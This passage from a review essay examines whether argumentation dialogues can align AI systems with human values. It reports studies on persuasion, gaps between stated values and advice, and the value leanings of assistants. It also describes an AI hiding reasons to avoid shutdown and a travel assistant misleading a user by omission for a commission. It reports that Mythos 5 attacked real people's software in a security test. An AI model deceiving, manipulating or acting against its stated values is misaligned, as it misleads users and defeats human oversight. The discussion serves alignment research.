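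Both rules also need the credences as inputs, and neither gives a reason for the assistant to have 95 per cent confidence in one theory. *Accounting for Context*, a later paper by Szabo and Modgil, is about how to shape these credences. Modgil lists it as submitted to the 2025 conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. People could dispute the credences through value deliberation, but that would need the comparison schemes that the group has yet to publish.

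### Trials and responses

The travel assistant and the Socratic model exist only as written examples. In 2025, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues still listed getting language models to use schemes in dialogue as future work. Users have tried a related system in two studies reported in *ADEA* (Hauptmann and colleagues, 2024), where university students discussed the ethics of future AI applications with a German-language program that drew on a prepared map of arguments. The studies produced more than 2,800 labelled remarks for training chatbots, but they did not test whether a person and a machine can reach a better decision together.

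Modgil's proposal seems to have drawn few published responses. His own group cites the 2017 paper as part of the motivation for the roadmap, for EthiX and for the tests of language models. Outside the group, Heinrich, Al Khatib and Stein used arguments from the EthiX dataset in *Multi-Class versus Means-End*, a 2025 study of how to classify schemes, but they did not take up the larger plan for value alignment.

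Two other publications on related subjects do not appear to discuss the proposal. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) reviews 172 papers on value alignment. It cites a 2022 paper by Szabo, Such, Criado and Modgil on combining quantitative and qualitative reasoning, but nothing with Modgil as first author. Its main search ended in November 2023, before the roadmap appeared. Henselmans and colleagues used critical questions to examine moral reasoning, much as the roadmap recommends, but their survey of earlier work credits Walton and does not mention Modgil. No published paper seems to dispute the proposal either.

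### The Delft alignment dialogues

A group based mainly at Delft University of Technology reached a similar idea, apparently independently. Chen, Tielman and colleagues (2022) described *AI Alignment Dialogues* as the first proposal, to their knowledge, for approaching alignment through dialogue. Modgil's papers of 2017 and 2018 came earlier, but the Delft group's survey of related work does not mention them, and the King's roadmap does not cite the Delft paper.

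The Delft researchers study software that helps people change their habits, for example by exercising more. Like Modgil, they object to learning values from behaviour alone. If someone who doesn't exercise wants to become fitter, an AI system that learned from her behaviour would learn the habit she wants to break. In their example, a user named John tells his support agent that he dislikes his exercise schedule. The agent asks whether he has lost motivation, learns that he wants more variety, and adds swimming.

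Chen and colleagues treat what users say in conversation as the ultimate source of information about their values, and leave aside what is morally right. The Delft dialogues therefore don't need a theory of which argument wins. Modgil, by contrast, starts from cases in which people do not yet know what they think, and he expects both sides to challenge each other's reasons.

*Human-Agent Alignment Dialogues* (Chen, 2026), a doctoral thesis, provides evidence from users. Its focus groups discussed several designs for such conversations. Questions that probed people's values often made them feel judged or guilty, and some participants found explicit mentions of values annoying or passive-aggressive. A large experiment then compared ways of asking users why they had not followed advice. With open questions, people felt they had given a more complete account but found the conversation more effortful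 and less pleasant. Multiple-choice questions were easier to answer but risked producing shallower information.

Chen also built a prototype that turns a user's answers into a network of linked facts about their goals and circumstances, and combines this with medical and behavioural knowledge to suggest what to do. If exercise would help, the prototype might recommend the gym to one person and a walk with friends to another. The thesis presents the prototype as showing that the approach is technically feasible.

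These findings matter for Modgil's proposal because its logic requires people to give reasons when someone asks "why?". Chen's participants were discussing lapses in their own health habits, where people may be quick to feel criticised, and they might not mind a question about a holiday. But if people find questions about their values unpleasant, some will give brief or evasive answers or end the conversation, and the correspondence result assumes that they do neither.

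## Would it work with an AI that can out-argue people?

Chen's findings suggest that people may be reluctant to take part in a dialogue about values. The AI system could also be a bad partner. It might deceive the person, or argue so well that she stops judging for herself. It might act against the conclusions it has argued for, or steer every discussion back to the same few values. Several experiments from 2026 are relevant to these objections, but none of them tested Modgil's proposal, so applying their results to it takes some inference.

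### A partner with its own goals

The correspondence result assumes that participants are honest and make every relevant move. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues call this reasonable because participants in an inquiry have collaborative aims. But the danger Modgil takes from Bostrom is an AI system whose aims are not collaborative. A system with a reason to avoid being switched off also has a reason to hide anything that would make people want to switch it off. This objection follows from Modgil's premises, and neither the 2017 nor the 2024 paper answers it.

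The system could mislead the user without lying. Suppose the travel assistant has information that the Miami resort also mistreats its staff. That gives it an argument, D, against the Miami holiday, B, just as the Amnesty report gives the user an argument, C, against the Dubai holiday, A. If the assistant mentions D, nothing attacks C or D, so the grounded set is {C, D} and neither holiday is justified. If it leaves D out, perhaps because the Miami resort pays it a commission, the grounded set is {B, C} and it books Miami. Everything it said was true, and the verdict follows from what the two of them said. The user could discover the omission only by looking into the Miami resort herself.

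The best reply is that value deliberation helps decide which values to act on, while the system's motive to cooperate has to come from somewhere else. One possible source is the system's permanent uncertainty about human values in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A system that has to learn a user's values to serve them would usually serve them less well if it misled her. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues use this uncertainty to explain why a system should ask questions. They don't use it to explain why a system should be honest, but that is a natural extension.

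That step has limits. A system that became confident it knew what was good for the user could have a reason to mislead her for her own good, as the AI systems do in Modgil's happiness example. The robot in the mathematical game also has the right motive by definition, whereas developers would have to instil it in a real system. Dialogue does not tell them how, so the proposal depends on someone solving another part of the alignment problem first. This is compatible with Modgil's claim that dialogue can "contribute" to alignment, but it means dialogue offers little protection against the uncooperative machine he was first worried about.

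### More arguments than anyone can check

An honest AI system might still overwhelm the person it is reasoning with. Modgil counts the system's greater knowledge as a benefit, but the best recent evidence suggests that AI systems are so persuasive because they can produce so much information.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations in total. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The strongest human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion 8.3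 points more than a chat about a neutral subject, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters. In a second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after practising against the AI that had out-persuaded them and seeing what it would have said in their place, but they did not improve significantly.

The AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held an AI system to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of about 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were hardly more likely to suspect their partner of making things up when more of the partner's claims were false (a correlation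 of 0.05). This is a difficulty for Modgil's case, because Mercier and Sperber's theory depends on listeners checking what others tell them.

Henselmans and colleagues cite these results to support a similar worry, that people may struggle to spot invalid justifications from such persuasive systems. Modgil's rules could make this harder. An unanswered move counts as winning, so if a system makes 37 claims in 15 minutes, its partner must challenge each one or let it stand. She can ask "why?" about any of them, but the system can answer in a second with several more claims.

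Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues could reply that in an inquiry the AI system is not supposed to persuade the user, who can challenge every reason it gives. The AI systems in the experiments had instructions to persuade, so the results do not show what a system instructed not to persuade would do.

The rule against persuasion would be hard to enforce, however. A program that manages the dialogue can check whether a move is a permitted reply, but it cannot easily determine why the system chose that move. A system could report only the true findings that support one side without making an illegal move. The 2024 roadmap also proposes that the system judge when to guide a conversation towards a conclusion, and guiding is difficult to distinguish from persuading.

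Limits on length and speed would be much easier to enforce, and the second experiment suggests they would help. But the AI would still be as persuasive as a coached debating champion. The user would also lose some of the benefit Modgil had in mind, since people who talked to the slower AI felt they had learned less.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring about lasting manipulation, but it is a problem for the plan to have AI systems learn people's refined values from dialogue. A system that recorded a user's values at the end of a conversation would do so when they had shifted most, and might keep using them long after the user had drifted back. Asking the user again some weeks later would be safer.

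### Saying one thing and doing another

Even if a dialogue reaches a good conclusion, the AI system may not act on it. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, measured how well models' advice matches their stated values. They wrote 4,941 requests for advice on everyday and social dilemmas. For each request, a model first stated which of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values the advice should encourage or discourage. It then gave advice twice, once directly and once after reasoning in four steps. Two other models identified the values that the advice supported. The table shows how well the stated values and the advice matched on 500 of the dilemmas. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and random guessing scores about 0.3.

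| Model | Direct advice | Advice after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |

Reasoning made the match worse in three of the four models. GPT-4o often mentioned values such as achievement and power in its reasoning but left them out of its advice.

The drops are small, and these models are well behind the best of late 2026. "Deliberation" in this study means a model reasoning alone, which is the kind of reasoning Modgil expects to go wrong. The score would also fall if a model sensibly revised its first view, which value deliberation should encourage. The study is better evidence that a model's stated values are a poor guide to its advice than that deliberation is harmful.

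The gap can be much more serious when a model acts instead of giving advice. Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during a security test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a subsequent report for the UK AI Security Institute, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that in simulated replays the model frequently attacked even where it stated, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people.

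A separate program might close the gap by allowing an action only if the argument for it belongs to the grounded set. The travel assistant could not then argue for Miami but book Dubai, because the booking software would accept only the justified option. This goes beyond the 2024 roadmap, but it fits well with Modgil's logic, which already identifies which options are justified.

Rakshit and colleagues offer some support for checking an AI's final output. They built a system that compared GPT-4o's finished advice with its stated values and rewrote the advice where the two differed. After two rounds, the match score had risen from 0.451 to 0.577. Correcting the model's reasoning instead raised the score only from 0.432 to 0.444. The same value-detection method guided the rewriting and scored it, which may have inflated the gain. But human judges who did not know which version was which preferred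 the rewritten advice about two-thirds of the time, excluding ties.

A formal link would work best for decisions that a program can recognise and block, such as a booking or a payment. Maintaining software or caring for a patient involves thousands of small actions, too many to argue about one by one. An argument built on a false premise would also pass the check unless someone challenged the premise. Mythos 5, for example, often reasoned on invalid grounds that the people it was attacking were part of a simulation. The link also wouldn't cover later decisions that the system makes on its own, using values it learned from an earlier dialogue. The system would have only a record of those values to follow, and the advice experiment gives little reason to trust that it would follow them.

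### Whose values?

In the holiday and abortion examples, one person talks to one AI system. If the system adapts to her, the dialogue may entrench the views she started with. If it does not, its own leanings may determine the outcome.

In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) found signs of both. They staged ten-turn conversations between an assistant model and a second model playing the user. Each conversation involved a choice between two legitimate values, either self-direction and security, or universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) and power. In some conversations they pushed only the simulated user towards one of the two values. In others they pushed both models, either towards the same value or towards opposite ones. They used the assistant's internal activity to estimate which value it was leaning towards.

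Left alone, the three assistants tended to favour self-direction and universalism. When only the user pushed, the assistant generally moved in the user's direction. When the user and the assistant pushed in opposite directions, the assistant's original leaning prevailed in 39 of 48 cases, regardless of which of them was pushing for it. The study used simulated users and three open models, and it measured the assistant's leaning, not whether anyone changed their mind. Still, it gives no reason to expect a language model to be a neutral partner by default.

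Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues answer that the AI should widen the range of ethical views under discussion. Someone who reasons from rights, for example, should also encounter arguments from consequences. Liscio and colleagues mention earlier research in which exposure to opposing reasons made people think less badly of their ideological opponents.

To do this reliably, the system would sometimes have to argue against both the user's leaning and its own. In the Delft experiments, when written instructions to favour a value ran against the assistant's leaning, they often stopped working after a few turns or even had the opposite effect. Altering the model's internal activity held up better, but in some directions it made the assistant break down and repeat itself. Argument schemes might help, because a program could work through the critical questions for every proposal, including whether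 the proposal demotes another value, and require an answer whatever the model's leaning. Someone would still have to decide which values the program should ask about.

Users may not welcome the challenge either. In 2017 Modgil imagined software that would search the web for arguments to break up the echo chambers of social media, but he asked whether a typical user would want it. He thought people's attitudes might have to change first, partly through education.

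Hearing a wider range of views is also different from hearing the people affected. The workers in Dubai matter to the choice of holiday only because the traveller happens to care about them. Henselmans and colleagues cite the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that a justification should be addressed to those it affects, so that they can contest it. They describe a weaker version in which an AI system predicts absent people's objections, but report that language models' simulations still fall short on contested ethical questions.

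Examples in Modgil's 2017 paper suggest including more people in the dialogue. The paper describes Parmenides, a prototype website that presents a policy proposal using the scheme for action and lets citizens accept or reject the proposal's assumptions. Modgil suggests adding AI systems to challenge citizens with further evidence and arguments. Another program he cites helps groups of clinicians argue about who should receive a donated organ. For a law on abortion, a dialogue among many people would be a better model than a conversation with one user.

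But it would not remove the disagreement. If half the participants put the right to life first and the other half the right to choose, the logic would leave them deadlocked. If they turned to methods for moral uncertainty, they would just dispute how much weight to give each theory instead. The group would still need a vote or some other procedure, and its members could reasonably disagree about which procedure is fair.
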